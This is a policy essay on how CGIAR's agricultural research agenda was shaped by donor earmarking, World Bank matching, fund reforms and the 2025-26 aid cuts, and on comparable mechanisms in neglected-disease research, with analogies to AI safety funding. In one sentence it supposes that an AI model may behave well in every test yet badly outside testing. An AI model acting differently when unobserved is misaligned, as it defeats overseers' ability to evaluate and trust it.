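Evenson and Gollin (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000*, combined records of new varieties in 11 crops with a model of world food markets. In the model, a smaller harvest raises prices, so farmers elsewhere plant more and consumers eat less. The first scenario assumed that developing countries received no modern varieties after 1965, while rich countries kept theirs. By 2000, yields in developing countries would have been about a fifth lower, food prices 35 to 66% higher, and calories per person 13 to 14% lower. The second scenario assumed that national research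 programmes carried on but the international centres never existed, in which case food prices would have been about a fifth higher. The second scenario is the better test of what the centres added, because it doesn't credit them with varieties that national breeders would have produced anyway.

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) uses the timing of new crop varieties, rather than a market model, to estimate their effect. Breeders produced good varieties of some crops years before others, and countries already grew different mixes of crops. A country that grew mostly wheat therefore benefited earlier than one that depended on cassava, for reasons that had little to do with government policy. The paper estimates that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that if they had all come ten years later, income per head in the developing world would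 have been 17% lower in 2010. This is much more than the value of the extra grain, because higher yields also let people leave farming for other work. The estimate could be too high if the economies of wheat and rice countries would have grown faster anyway, and it includes the work of national breeders.

Alston and colleagues asked whether CGIAR was worth its cost. They put its spending from 1960 to 2010 at $59.7 billion in present value, meaning that they used interest to convert sums from different years to their worth in 2016. They compared costs with benefits in three ways:

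- They collected earlier studies of particular research programmes and put the results on a common scale. The median benefit was about ten times the cost, both for CGIAR and for national programmes in developing countries. Each study made its own assumption about what farmers would otherwise have grown.
- They added up the benefits of nine very successful breeding projects, which came to $1,783 billion. Crediting CGIAR with a quarter of this, and its partners with the rest, gave benefits of 7.5 times everything CGIAR had spent. Counting only the costs of the centres that did the work gave a ratio of ten.
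- They valued all the growth in developing countries' farm output that extra land, labour and other inputs could not explain. If research by CGIAR and national programmes caused half of it, the two together returned about ten times their cost.

The SoAR Foundation, which campaigns for agricultural research, paid for the study, and Alston and colleagues recommend at least doubling public spending. Still, the second method's result is hard to dismiss, because CGIAR would have covered all its costs even if it was responsible for only one-thirtieth of the benefits from those nine projects.

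### Objections to the estimates

The hardest question is how much credit national programmes deserve. A centre might make the original cross between two plants, but national scientists then adapted the result to local soils and pests. Gardner (2003), in *Global Public Goods From the CGIAR*, concludes that nobody can convincingly separate the two contributions, and points out that there would still have been national research without the centres. The split matters more to a donor choosing between them than to judging whether the money was well spent, since the benefits of crop breeding far exceeded the costs of both. The price effects in Evenson and Gollin's two scenarios suggest that the centres deserve very roughly a third to a half of the credit, so the quarter that Alston and colleagues assumed looks cautious.

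Another objection is that a few crops produced most of the gains. Economists tend to study successes, so an average of their studies may overstate CGIAR's returns. Comparing the benefits of nine projects with the cost of the whole organisation addresses this bias, because that cost includes the failures. But it doesn't show that the rest of the work was worth doing. Gardner found strong evidence of high returns only for crop breeding, and little evidence either way for research on policy and the environment or for training. Results also take so long to reach farmers that even recent studies mostly measure research from a decade or more earlier. A return of ten to one on rice and wheat is therefore a poor guide to the returns on further spending, especially on a new subject.

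Estimates that count only the value of crops leave out environmental damage. The new varieties did best with plenty of fertiliser and water, and growing them polluted rivers and drained aquifers in some places. Defenders reply that higher yields let the world grow its food on less land. Alston and colleagues list a smaller farmed area among the benefits, and Gollin, Hansen and Wingender found no sign that the varieties had caused farmland to expand. This is a good answer to the charge that the varieties destroyed forests, but it doesn't address the harm to water supplies. In response to such environmental worries, the Technical Advisory Committee recommended in 1992 that the share of spending on natural resources rise from 13% to between 17% and 19%.

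The gains were also uneven. Evenson and Gollin found that consumers generally benefited from cheaper food, but farmers benefited only where their costs fell more than prices did. Farmers who could not use the new seed had to sell the same harvest for less. Migration may have evened out some of the loss. The 1992 review cites studies by the rice institute which found that wages differed only slightly between parts of Asia that had benefited from the new varieties and parts that had missed out. Alston and colleagues argue that most of the benefits reached poor people, who grow and eat these crops, but they did not measure the effect on poverty.

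### Conditions that helped the centres succeed

Crop breeders could measure their progress by planting old and new wheat side by side and weighing the harvest, which was what farmers wanted more of. An aid official with no training in genetics could see that Mexican yields had doubled. Donors could therefore keep giving the centres unrestricted money and still tell whether it was working. Alignment researchers have no such measure, because a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly outside testing.

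Seed also moved freely between countries. Genes from Japan improved Mexican wheat, which then spread to India and Pakistan. National breeders could adapt a centre's plants without buying a licence. CGIAR set up a board in 1974 to help collect and conserve seeds, and by the early 1980s the centres' seed banks held more than a third of the world's collected crop varieties. AI companies do not share their most capable models this freely.

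CGIAR started with only 17 members, two of which paid a large part of the bill, so the donors could agree by consensus. The United States also had a selfish reason to contribute. Alston and colleagues cite an estimate that American agriculture gained enough from CGIAR's improved wheat and rice to cover the cost of the entire system.

Finally, the centres had little commercial competition. Farmers can save wheat and rice grain and plant it the next year, so seed companies had little reason to invest in those crops for poor countries. The centres could hire good breeders without bidding against industry, and no company lost sales when the centres gave seed away. The committee tried to keep competition low. It declined to start major breeding programmes for crops such as coffee and cotton, partly because others were already doing the research. It also expected to do less on maize as companies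 moved into hybrid seed, which farmers have to buy again each year. An AI safety institute would face competition from the start, since the companies whose models it wants to study are also trying to hire its researchers.

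## Why did the agricultural centres lose control of their agenda?

CGIAR's centres lost control of their agenda because dozens of donors each attached conditions to their money, and the World Bank stopped using its own contribution to correct for those donors' choices. CGIAR created a common fund in 2010 to reverse the trend, but by 2015 donors were earmarking more than three-quarters of that fund too. In 2025, CGIAR lost much of its funding.

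### From filling gaps to matching

The World Bank used to fill the funding gaps that other donors left in the Technical Advisory Committee's plan. When CGIAR ran short of money in 1993 and 1994, the Bank began matching other donors' contributions instead, whether or not those donors were following the plan.

Suppose the plan gives 60% of the money to programme A and 40% to programme B. The other donors prefer B, so they give A $30 million and B $50 million. The Bank has $20 million to add. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

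| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for $100 million | 60 | 40 |
| Other donors give | 30 | 50 |
| Total if the Bank fills gaps | 50 | 50 |
| Total if the Bank matches | 37.5 | 62.5 |

As a gap-filler, the Bank gives the whole $20 million to A. This doesn't fully restore the planned balance, because the other donors have already given B more than its share and the Bank cannot take any of it back. The Bank would need $45 million to do that. If it instead matches donations, it adds 25 cents to every dollar. Both programmes grow, but A still gets 37.5% of the total, the share the other donors chose.

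Matching also makes earmarking more attractive. Say the other donors give A $40 million and B $20 million, and the Bank again has $20 million. The plan allots $48 million of the $80 million total to A and $32 million to B, so a Bank that fills gaps gives A $8 million and B $12 million. If a donor now moves $5 million from A to B, the Bank moves $5 million the other way and the totals stay the same, so a donor who wants to direct the research gains nothing by earmarking. Under matching, the Bank adds a third to every dollar, so the donor's decision moves almost $6.7 million. A government that matched AI companies' grants for safety research would likewise add public money to whatever the companies preferred.

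In a funding crisis, however, matching gives centres a reason to raise more money. A centre that raises another dollar keeps it and receives matching money as well, whereas a funder that fills gaps in budgets may respond by giving that centre a dollar less. To help its centres raise more, CGIAR also widened its official agenda to include projects that donors liked but the committee had ranked lower. In 2003, the World Bank's evaluation department concluded that matching and the wider agenda had changed CGIAR from "science-driven" to "donor-driven", and recommended that the Bank stop matching.

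The Bank could not have kept the old system going indefinitely. By 2001 it was giving $50 million of CGIAR's $359 million budget, or about 14%, less than the 20% in the example. As the other donors moved further from the plan, the Bank would have needed more and more money to bring the total back in line with it.

### What earmarking did to the research

Earmarking was rising before the Bank changed its method, and it kept rising afterwards. The table's 1971 figure comes from Alston and colleagues, and the 1992 and 2001 figures come from the World Bank. The last two come from *Brief history of the CGIAR Fund* (Wadsworth, 2016). Wadsworth was executive secretary to the fund's council.

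| Year | Share of CGIAR funding that donors earmarked |
|---|---|
| 1971 | about 20% |
| 1992 | 36% |
| 2001 | 57% |
| 2010 | about 66% |
| 2014 | about 65% |

The definitions changed over time, so small differences mean little. The 2014 figure even counts money as unrestricted when the donor had chosen which research programme it would fund. But the large increase in the restricted share between 1992 and 2001 is real, and it happened while CGIAR's total funding was shrinking by 1.8% a year after inflation. Together, they cut the unrestricted money by roughly 40% in nine years.

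Spending on research to raise farm productivity, such as plant breeding, fell by 6.5% a year over the same period, or about 45% in all. Spending on policy and the environment rose by about a third. This was odd, because CGIAR's best evidence of success came from breeding. The World Bank's evaluators gave several reasons for the shift. The Green Revolution had a bad reputation among voters in some donor countries, so breeding was hard to defend there. Environmental groups had gained influence, especially after the Rio conference of 1992. Many developing countries were also neglecting their own research institutes, and donors asked CGIAR's centres to do local work that those institutes should have done.

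Some of this was sensible, because intensive farming had damaged soils and water supplies, and the Technical Advisory Committee had itself recommended more research on natural resources in 1992. In their response to the evaluation, the Bank's managers accepted that earmarking had diverted some centres from their core research, but thought it too sweeping to call CGIAR less focused, since several expert panels had urged it to broaden its work. This is a fair defence of the move into environmental research, but it doesn't explain the decline in breeding, which the committee had not wanted.

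The seed banks are a clearer example of how work goes underfunded when nobody in particular wants to pay for it. They held 600,000 samples that breeders anywhere might one day need, which makes them about as pure a public good as agricultural research has. The evaluators found that the seed banks had too little money to maintain the samples properly.

Earmarking also made the 16 centres compete with each other, because each now needed its own donors rather than the committee's approval. The centres' boards, with about 220 members in total, chose their own successors. In 1998 an outside review proposed a central legal body that could act for all the centres, but CGIAR's members rejected it the following year. They still decided by consensus, which had been manageable in 1971 but now effectively gave each of the 62 members a veto over reform.

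Meanwhile, CGIAR's success attracted more work. In the World Bank's longer technical report, a former chairman recalls that "donors have tended to pile on it new tasks and new expectations", each close enough to the existing mission to seem reasonable. By 1998 the mission covered poverty, food security, training, policy advice and natural resource management. Almost any project fits a mission that broad, so a centre has little reason to turn down an earmarked grant.

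### A common fund with three windows

In 2008 CGIAR began a reform meant to fix most of this. It set up a common fund in 2010, and from 2011 it grouped nearly all the centres' work into 15 large research programmes, each run by several centres. A council of donors approved the programmes' budgets. The reformers wanted more money overall, commitments lasting several years, and a larger share of unrestricted funding.

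The fund was originally meant to be a single pot of money. During the negotiations, some donors asked to choose which programmes they supported, partly because they could draw on budgets for forestry or health as well as agriculture. Others wanted to go on supporting particular centres. The fund therefore opened with three "windows", and only Window 1 let CGIAR choose where the money went.

| Window | What the donor chooses | Share of the fund in 2011 | Share of the fund in 2015 |
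|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 66% | 22% |
| 2 | A research programme | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | A centre | 16% | 55% |

The reformers had intended Window 3 as a temporary way to give centres general support while their donors got used to funding programmes. Instead, donors used it to pay for specific projects under side agreements, and they reacted strongly when anyone suggested closing it. By 2015 a Window 3 contribution worked much like a grant made outside the fund, except that it qualified the donor for a seat on the council. A donor could therefore earmark everything it gave and still help decide how CGIAR spent other donors' unrestricted money.

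Windows 1 and 2 brought back gap-filling in another form. The council set a budget for each programme, Window 2 money counted toward it first, and Window 1 made up the difference. For example, the livestock and fish programme was popular with Window 2 donors, so only 4% of its pooled money came from Window 1. According to Wadsworth, the centres running popular programmes argued that they should not lose Window 1 money for attracting donors. Some of those donors objected that their gifts were merely replacing other people's. These were natural objections from the centres and donors that gap-filling was designed to restrain, and CGIAR partly gave in to them.

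Donors differed in how much they let CGIAR decide where their money went. Between 2011 and 2015, the World Bank, Britain, Sweden and Norway gave mainly through Window 1, while the United States, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation gave mainly through Window 3. Wadsworth suggests that the Window 3 donors had more staff to manage research and wanted to be closer to it. Britain had been a committed supporter of pooling, but in 2015 it moved a large part of its Window 1 money to selected programmes after an independent review of their performance. The review was a good reason to earmark, but the change left CGIAR with less money to allocate.

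### More money, but still no priorities

The fund did well when judged by growth. CGIAR's annual spending rose by 68% after the fund began and reached $1.1 billion in 2014, compared with a rise of 51% in the previous five years. Wadsworth thinks the fund probably had a major effect, but admits there is no evidence of what donors would have given without it. And most of the growth came through Window 3.

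The research programmes planned to receive $3.2 billion between 2011 and 2014 but got only $2.7 billion. Pooled money from Windows 1 and 2 fell 35% short of the plan, while earmarked money slightly exceeded it. The rice programme received less than half its planned pooled money but 43% more earmarked money than planned, so it got 80% of its budget. The wheat programme received all its planned pooled money but only 38% of its planned earmarked money, so it got half its budget.

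CGIAR approved the programmes one at a time over about 18 months, so the council never had the full set in front of it and did not compare programmes when setting their budgets. Wadsworth concludes that the budgets mostly reflected what each lead centre had received in the past.

*Synthesis and Lessons Learned from 15 CRP Evaluations* (Birner and Byerlee, 2016) reached much the same conclusion from separate evaluations of every programme. CGIAR had recognised in 2011 that it needed priorities for the whole system, but had lacked the time or resources to set them. The eight priorities in its 2016 strategy were too general to help anyone choose between programmes. Some programmes had developed better ways of ranking their own projects, but there was little sign that the rankings affected spending. Birner and Byerlee point out that when a body sets no priorities, its existing pattern of spending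 continues by default and in effect sets them.

The evaluators found that every programme fitted CGIAR's overall goals. These were to reduce poverty, improve food security, nutrition and health, and manage natural resources well, and it is hard to think of agricultural research that fits none of them. The evaluators were more positive about the science, some of which was world-class, but the differences in quality between centres had not narrowed much, and laboratories and equipment were underfunded.

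The funding became less stable after 2015. MOPAN's *Organisational Performance Brief* (2020), an assessment by a network of donor governments, reports that Window 1 and 2 money fell by 24% between 2016 and 2017, while CGIAR's total funding fell by only 6%. As a result, many centres had to put more effort into fundraising. MOPAN credited the joint programmes with getting centres to cooperate, but thought CGIAR's work still too often resembled a collection of separate projects.

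Donors can behave differently when the rules are stricter. Wadsworth notes that many of the same governments give to the Global Fund, which pays for the treatment and prevention of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and severely restricts earmarking. They also promise it money years in advance, whereas CGIAR's fund received no more than about 40% of its annual income under formal multi-year agreements. This suggests that the governments were able to pool their money, but CGIAR had offered them a way to keep control of it and most of them took it.

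### One CGIAR

The next reform, One CGIAR, aimed to bring the independent centres under common governance and management. CGIAR's council approved money for the transition in June 2020 (CGIAR, *Chair's Summary, SC10*, 2020). The case for the reform was strong on paper because fifteen centres ran separate systems for finance, staff and audits, and any major decision required negotiation among all of them and the donors.

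In an open letter in 2020, IPES-Food, a panel of experts on food policy, warned that the merger could worsen the imbalance of power between the large donors and the developing countries that CGIAR was meant to serve. A donor can win over a single board more easily than fifteen independent ones.

Supporters of One CGIAR, which put the centres under one board, thought unity would strengthen the centres in dealing with donors. CGIAR's *Meeting Summary* (2023) records that at a council meeting in May 2023 they pointed to CGIAR's "unified voice" at the G7 and G20 and to a new system that let donors see results across all the centres. Individual centres were certainly vulnerable to pressure from donors. In 2023 the Gates Foundation and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) supplied 56% of the grants received by CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, according to Agro & Food Processing's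 *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*, so CIMMYT could not easily refuse either of them. But a single board does not remove the conditions on the centres' grants, so One CGIAR could have helped only if donors had also moved their money into the pool.

The centres seem to have resisted the reform. In April 2023, three years after it began, the board's new chair made it a priority to rebuild trust with them and make the pace of integration more predictable, according to CGIAR (2023). By the end of 2025, CGIAR was paying to finish the transition and leaving some of the central posts empty. In June 2026, according to its own announcement, CGIAR replaced the board with one made up of the chairs of 12 centres' boards and six independent members. This gave the body its fourth name, after the System Management Board, the System Board and the Integrated Partnership Board.

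This gave the centres two-thirds of the seats on the body that oversees them. CGIAR's council expects the chairs to act in the common interest, and CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026) calls for careful management of conflicts of interest. The council also had to encourage one centre, the forestry-focused Landscape Alliance, to take up its seat. In slides from the same year, CGIAR acknowledged a risk of "reform fatigue".

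### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

CGIAR had planned to raise $4 billion between 2025 and 2027. Then the US government dismantled USAID. The agency had spent about $150 million a year on agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *With indiscriminate cuts to food programs, the U.S., not nature, is destabilizing* (2026).

In its financing plan, CGIAR (2025) originally budgeted $343.5 million for 2025 from Windows 1 and 2 and some smaller sources. It then expected to spend only $264.4 million that year and budgeted $221.1 million for 2026, 36% less than the original 2025 budget. The table shows the figures for some of the research programmes, in millions of dollars.

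| Programme | Original 2025 budget | Revised 2025 budget | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop breeding | 51.8 | 36.0 | 21.6 |
| Sustainable farming | 36.0 | 25.1 | 15.2 |
| Livestock and fish | 28.4 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| Seed banks | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Climate | 18.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Digital tools | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| All programmes | 288.7 | 219.6 | 177.0 |

Pooled funding for breeding fell by 58%. That figure excludes Window 3 and direct grants, so total funding for breeding research could have fallen by more or less. The seed banks, which had been short of money in the 1990s, kept their full budget because CGIAR had agreed to protect it.

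The cuts coincided with CGIAR's most serious attempt in years to set priorities. In an update on its research, CGIAR (2025) admitted that it had divided the 2025 money according to what centres were already doing. For 2026 it started again, funding the seed banks first and then setting minimum amounts for work on training, digital tools and gender. It divided the rest among nine programmes according to how much each was projected to contribute to CGIAR's goals by 2040, but no programme could lose more than 40%. Breeding lost exactly 40%, so the projections alone would apparently have cut it further.

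That result is surprising given breeding's record, and the projections may explain it more than breeding does. But the method applied to little money. Donors had already assigned $92.5 million of the $177 million to particular programmes. The seed banks and the minimum payments took about $35 million of the rest, which left about $50 million to divide by expected impact. CGIAR's total budget in 2024 was about $1 billion, so the new method was used to allocate about 5% of it.

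The published budgets do not show how much of the fall was due to the United States. CGIAR blamed general pressure on aid budgets, and other governments were cutting too. Britain was reducing its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, and France planned to cut its aid budget by 37% in 2025, according to SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships*. If the United States was still giving mainly through Window 3 and direct grants, as it had a decade earlier, then much of its cut fell on the centres' own budgets and doesn't appear in the table. CIMMYT, for example, got about a quarter of its 2023 grants from USAID.

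CGIAR used its reserves to offset part of the fall in donations. The fund it keeps for late payments and emergencies held $124 million at the start of 2024, and CGIAR expected it to end 2025 at $37.5 million, below its target of $50 million. That would leave CGIAR much less to draw on if donations fell again in 2026.

The cuts also reached university laboratories that work on similar problems. The Pulitzer Center reports that only one of the affected American laboratories, a Kansas State lab that works on hardy cereals, kept its federal funding. Its funding now comes one year at a time, but a crop trial takes several growing seasons.

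### Complaints from CGIAR's friends

In June 2026 two groups that have long campaigned for agricultural research, the Australian Crawford Fund and the American Food Security Leadership Council, published a harsh assessment of CGIAR. *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (Crawford Fund, 2026), signed by the heads of both groups, calls the centres indispensable and recommends giving them more money. But it argues that CGIAR is working on too many things, with five "impact areas" covering 13 different concepts, and that its newer lines of work have achieved little. It describes CGIAR's governance as top-heavy and expensive, and proposes replacing the headquarters in France with a small team spread across the centres.

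The central organisation's 2026 budget of $44 million was equal to about 4% of CGIAR's total spending in 2024, but a fifth of the pooled budget. About $9 million of the $44 million pays for independent advice and evaluation, which donors would presumably want to keep. Savings on the rest would still matter to a programme like breeding, whose pooled budget had fallen by about $30 million since the original 2025 plan.

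The critics' other complaint is that only about a third of CGIAR's funding goes to the system as a whole or to its established programmes. They want each donor to give at least 75% of its contribution as general support. CGIAR's council agreed that month that setting priorities requires flexible funding, though it also reaffirmed the five impact areas.

The 75% target would give scientists the kind of stability they had in the 1970s, but it might not restore a shared agenda, because the critics would count general support for a single centre toward the target. If every donor gave unrestricted money to its favourite centre, each centre could plan its own work, but the balance between rice, cassava and livestock would still depend on which centres donors favoured. The World Bank corrected for this in the 1970s and 1980s. The critics' small central team would allocate whatever donors gave to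 the system as a whole, so it could correct the balance only if those donations were large enough.

### How much of this was capture?

Some donors had goals other than CGIAR's mission. The World Bank's evaluators found that donors had tied contributions to their own nationals and institutions, which helps those people more than it helps poor farmers. But to capture CGIAR, a donor would also have had to control its priorities, and no single donor did.

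A donor could come much closer to controlling a single centre. The Gates Foundation alone supplied about 30% of CIMMYT's grants in 2023, and may have had a decisive say in what CIMMYT worked on. Such heavy influence would be capture only if the foundation had used it against CIMMYT's mission, and its share of funding doesn't show whether it did. In 2003, the Bank's executive directors made a useful distinction between earmarked funding and broader requirements, such as a priority on Africa, that might serve development well.

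The World Bank also had a conflict of interest, because one of its vice presidents both chaired CGIAR and argued for CGIAR's funding inside the Bank. The evaluators thought this made it harder for the Bank to press for reform, but the Bank's managers denied that it had done any harm. Today the centres are a more likely source of capture. Their past income shaped the 2011 budgets, their past work shaped the 2025 budgets, and their chairs now hold most of the seats on the board. So far this looks more like inertia than a deliberate effort to protect themselves. But the Crawford Fund recommends shrinking or merging some centres, and the new board will have to decide whether to do that to its own members' centres.

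Most of the damage before 2025 came from fragmentation. Donors chose what to fund separately, and nobody was responsible for the overall agenda. A donor acted reasonably if it funded forestry because its voters cared about forests, or local training because a government had neglected it. Removing the most powerful donor would not have solved the problem, since the others would still have chosen separately. Bureaucracy made things worse, because each reorganisation took up years of staff time and left donors as free to earmark funds as before.

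The cuts of 2025 and 2026 came because governments reduced foreign aid, for reasons that had little to do with how CGIAR chose its research. Better governance would not have replaced the money, but governance did affect which work was lost. CGIAR could protect the seed banks because it had set aside pooled money for them in advance, while projects that depended on USAID grants had no backup funding when USAID closed.

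## How has global health directed research toward neglected diseases?

CGIAR's donors could build their own institutes because few companies wanted to breed rice for poor farmers. Funders of global health have had to work with companies from the start because drug makers have many of the compounds, factories and skills needed for a new medicine. The funders have given grants, managed drug development themselves and promised to buy finished vaccines. All three methods have produced something useful, but the right one for a problem depends largely on how much the funder already knows about the solution.

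Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The maker of a less dangerous drug had stopped producing it in 1995 because it earned no profit, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*.

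Patents do little to help in such cases. A patent lets a company charge more than a drug costs to make, but this only brings in money if somebody can pay the higher price. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to develop and 20,000 patients a year can each pay $10 above the cost of production. The company would earn $200,000 a year and need 500 years to recover its money.

### How large is the gap?

Campaigners called the mismatch between health research spending and the burden of disease the "10/90 gap". In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent group of experts, estimated that about 5% of the world's spending on health research went specifically to the problems of developing countries. Those countries bore 93% of the years of life lost to preventable deaths. *Prioritizing International Health* (Eberlee, 2001) traces the idea from that commission through a World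 Bank report in 1993 and an expert committee in 1996. The Global Forum for Health Research began work in 1998 to help close the gap. According to the Forum's version, given in Jupp's letter *The 10/90 Gap*, less than 10% of the $73 billion spent each year went to 90% of the world's health problems.

The slogan attracted attention, but it is a poor guide to what to fund. Heart disease and cancer also kill many people in poor countries, so research on them in rich countries can help both. Some patients die because a cheap existing treatment doesn't reach them, and more drug research may not fix that. Like the congruence analysis that CGIAR used for crops, the slogan compares spending with the size of a problem, but not with the chance that research will solve it. Its figures are also decades old, so they shouldn't be used to describe spending today.

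The best current figures come from G-FINDER, an annual survey of funders and companies. It covers research on new products for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, so its totals are not comparable with the $73 billion. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the 2023 total at $4.17 billion, almost $650 million below the peak in 2018. Governments supplied 63%, the lowest share on record. Philanthropies, mainly the Gates Foundation, gave $929 million, or about 22%, and companies paid for most of the rest. Funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third fall in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026).

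The money is also concentrated. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the funding that went to particular diseases in 2023. Yaws, a bacterial skin disease, received almost nothing, and trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. The lack of trachoma funding may be reasonable, since doctors already have an effective antibiotic that its manufacturer donates. But Impact Global Health also found that funders often cut research on a disease after regulators approve a product for it, and suspects that they sometimes forget about one disease while pursuing another.

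### TDR: a research programme that answers to governments

The Special Programme for Research and Training in Tropical Diseases (TDR) is the oldest of the international mechanisms. The World Health Organization (WHO) has hosted it since 1975 and sponsors it together with UNICEF, the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank. TDR gives grants, coordinates studies and trains scientists in countries where the diseases are common.

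A Joint Coordinating Board of 28 members governs TDR. Contributors to TDR's budget choose 12 of the members, WHO's regional committees choose six governments, the board itself chooses another six, and the four sponsors have a seat each. Donors therefore choose fewer than half of the members, whereas each of CGIAR's early donors decided for itself which centres to support. The chair also moves between richer and poorer countries. TDR lists chairs from Sweden, Zambia, Luxembourg and Sri Lanka between 2014 and 2025.

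TDR chooses its work in roughly four steps:

1. The staff consult governments and WHO's disease programmes, then draft a strategy for about six years.
2. Scientific working groups, which TDR (2026) describes as independent experts, advise on each area of work and help to select projects.
3. A Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee reviews the whole programme once a year. It advises the director and reports to the board.
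4. The board approves the strategy and the budget. A smaller standing committee follows progress between its annual meetings.

TDR's strategy for 2024 to 2029 covers epidemics, the elimination of diseases of poverty, the effects of climate change on health, and resistance to drugs and insecticides. When the board approved it, the chair praised research "based on the needs of countries and not dictated from outside", according to TDR. The four headings are broad enough to fit many projects, as CGIAR's were, so what TDR funds probably depends more on the working groups than on the strategy.

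One of TDR's most useful studies tested a way to deliver existing treatments. In the campaign against river blindness, a parasitic disease, African villages had organised their own distribution of the drug ivermectin. TDR sponsored a trial to see whether villages could deliver other treatments in the same way. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers worked in 35 health districts at seven sites in Cameroon, Nigeria and Uganda. At each site, they randomly chose four districts to add bed nets, malaria treatment, vitamin A and tuberculosis treatment, and kept the fifth as a comparison. Coverage of the malaria measures more than doubled, while tuberculosis treatment did no better than under the usual system. Companies would have had little reason to fund this trial, because they couldn't have patented the delivery method.

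### Drug developers without laboratories

TDR also helped to set up bodies that specialise in developing products. A product development partnership is a non-profit that funds and manages the development of drugs or vaccines by outside laboratories and companies. About a dozen of them began around the turn of the century. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which Médecins Sans Frontières founded in 2003 with five partner institutions, including the Pasteur Institute in Paris, works roughly as follows:

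1. Doctors and health officials describe the treatment they need, such as tablets that a village nurse can give.
2. DNDi searches for promising compounds, often in companies' collections.
3. It pays laboratories to test the compounds and hospitals to run trials.
4. After each stage it decides whether to continue, and it can move the money to another compound.
5. A company registers the drug and manufactures it.

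A German company had studied fexinidazole and dropped it decades before DNDi found it again in 2005, while looking through a class of neglected chemicals. DNDi then developed it with Sanofi, the French company that had inherited it. The main trial, in 394 patients with late-stage sleeping sickness, compared ten days of fexinidazole tablets with the standard drug combination, which requires infusions in hospital. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91% of patients on fexinidazole and 98% of those on the combination. The difference was within the limit that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable for an oral treatment. DNDi calls fexinidazole the first short, all-oral treatment for both stages of the disease.

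Screening and earlier treatments caused most of the decline in sleeping sickness, from about 38,000 reported cases in 1998 to fewer than 1,000 in 2018. Fexinidazole came too late to explain most of it, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), which has most of the cases, approved the drug only at the end of 2018. New drugs may matter more for eliminating the remaining cases, because remote clinics can use tablets. In June 2026 the DRC registered acoziborole, another drug from DNDi and Sanofi, which cures the disease with a single dose.

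The Meningitis Vaccine Project had to develop a vaccine that met a target price. An epidemic of group A meningitis in 1996 and 1997 caused more than 250,000 reported cases in Africa, and health ministers asked for help. In 2001 the Gates Foundation gave $70 million to create the project, a partnership between WHO and PATH, a health non-profit. African officials said their countries could introduce a vaccine and keep using it only if it cost less than $0.50 a dose.

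The Meningitis Vaccine Project first approached a large multinational company. Those talks ended in 2002 because of the price and the opportunity cost, meaning what the company could have earned by using its staff and factories for something else (Tiffay, Jodar and colleagues, 2015, *The Evolution of the Meningitis Vaccine Project*). The project then became a "virtual vaccine company" with no factory. It arranged for the Serum Institute of India to learn how to make the bacterial sugar in the vaccine and attach it to a protein, which helps the immune system remember the sugar. The project also organised the trials and the applications to regulators. It helped a cheaper manufacturer acquire the skills it lacked, instead of paying a multinational enough to change its mind.

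The vaccine, MenAfriVac, met the price target. Health workers gave it to more than 220 million people in 16 countries between 2010 and 2015, and in 2013 laboratories confirmed only four cases of group A meningitis across the 26 countries most at risk, according to *Innovations in vaccinology*. The original grant comes to about 32 cents per person vaccinated, not counting the cost of the doses and the campaigns.

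Sambo, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *A Vaccine Meets Its Promise*, call the results a "stunning success". Some of them headed organisations that took part, but later evidence mostly supports their view. *What is the epidemiology of meningitis and the impact of epidemic response* (2026) estimates that the vaccine reduced meningitis cases in the 26 countries by 68% (margin of error 50% to 81%). Yearly cases fell from 13.6 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 3.6 in 2023. Other changes can also cause a fall over time, especially in a disease that comes in waves, but the near disappearance of the one group of bacteria that MenAfriVac targets is much harder to explain without the vaccine. Outbreaks still occur every year because other bacteria also cause meningitis.

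Partnerships work on products for a decade or more, so they need long-term donors. Anderson reports that their funding for neglected diseases fell for five straight years, reaching a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, cut its grants to them by almost a quarter in 2024. Britain, their largest government funder, raised its contribution that year from $40 million to about $62 million, but has since been cutting its aid budget. In the autumn of 2026, a senior official at Germany's research ministry called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned that being good would no longer guarantee their funding.

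DNDi reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025, but its donors still leave it a fair amount of freedom. DNDi (2026) lists €14.1 million in unrestricted funding from governments and international organisations that year, against about €17 million in restricted funding. Unrestricted money is especially useful to a partnership because, if one drug fails, the partnership can fund another without asking the donor. DNDi has also agreed to explore sharing expertise and resources with similar groups for malaria and antibiotics, according to Health Policy Watch's *Non-Profit Malaria and Neglected Diseases R&D Groups Pool Resources*.

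### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, kills many young children. A vaccine went on sale in the United States in 2000, but it was too expensive for poor countries and did not cover some of the strains common there. Five governments and the Gates Foundation tried to solve these problems with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy vaccines, which they backed with $1.5 billion.

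The promise deals with the hold-up problem, which Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) analyse in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. Say a company must spend $300 million on research and a factory to make 100 million doses, and each dose then costs $1 to produce. It needs at least $4 a dose to break even. But once it has spent the $300 million, a buyer can offer $1.10, and the company is better off accepting than selling nothing. A company that expects this won't build the factory. A binding promise made beforehand prevents the buyer from lowering the price later.

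The pneumococcal scheme, which started in 2009, worked like this:

1. Experts set out what the vaccine had to do, including which strains it had to cover.
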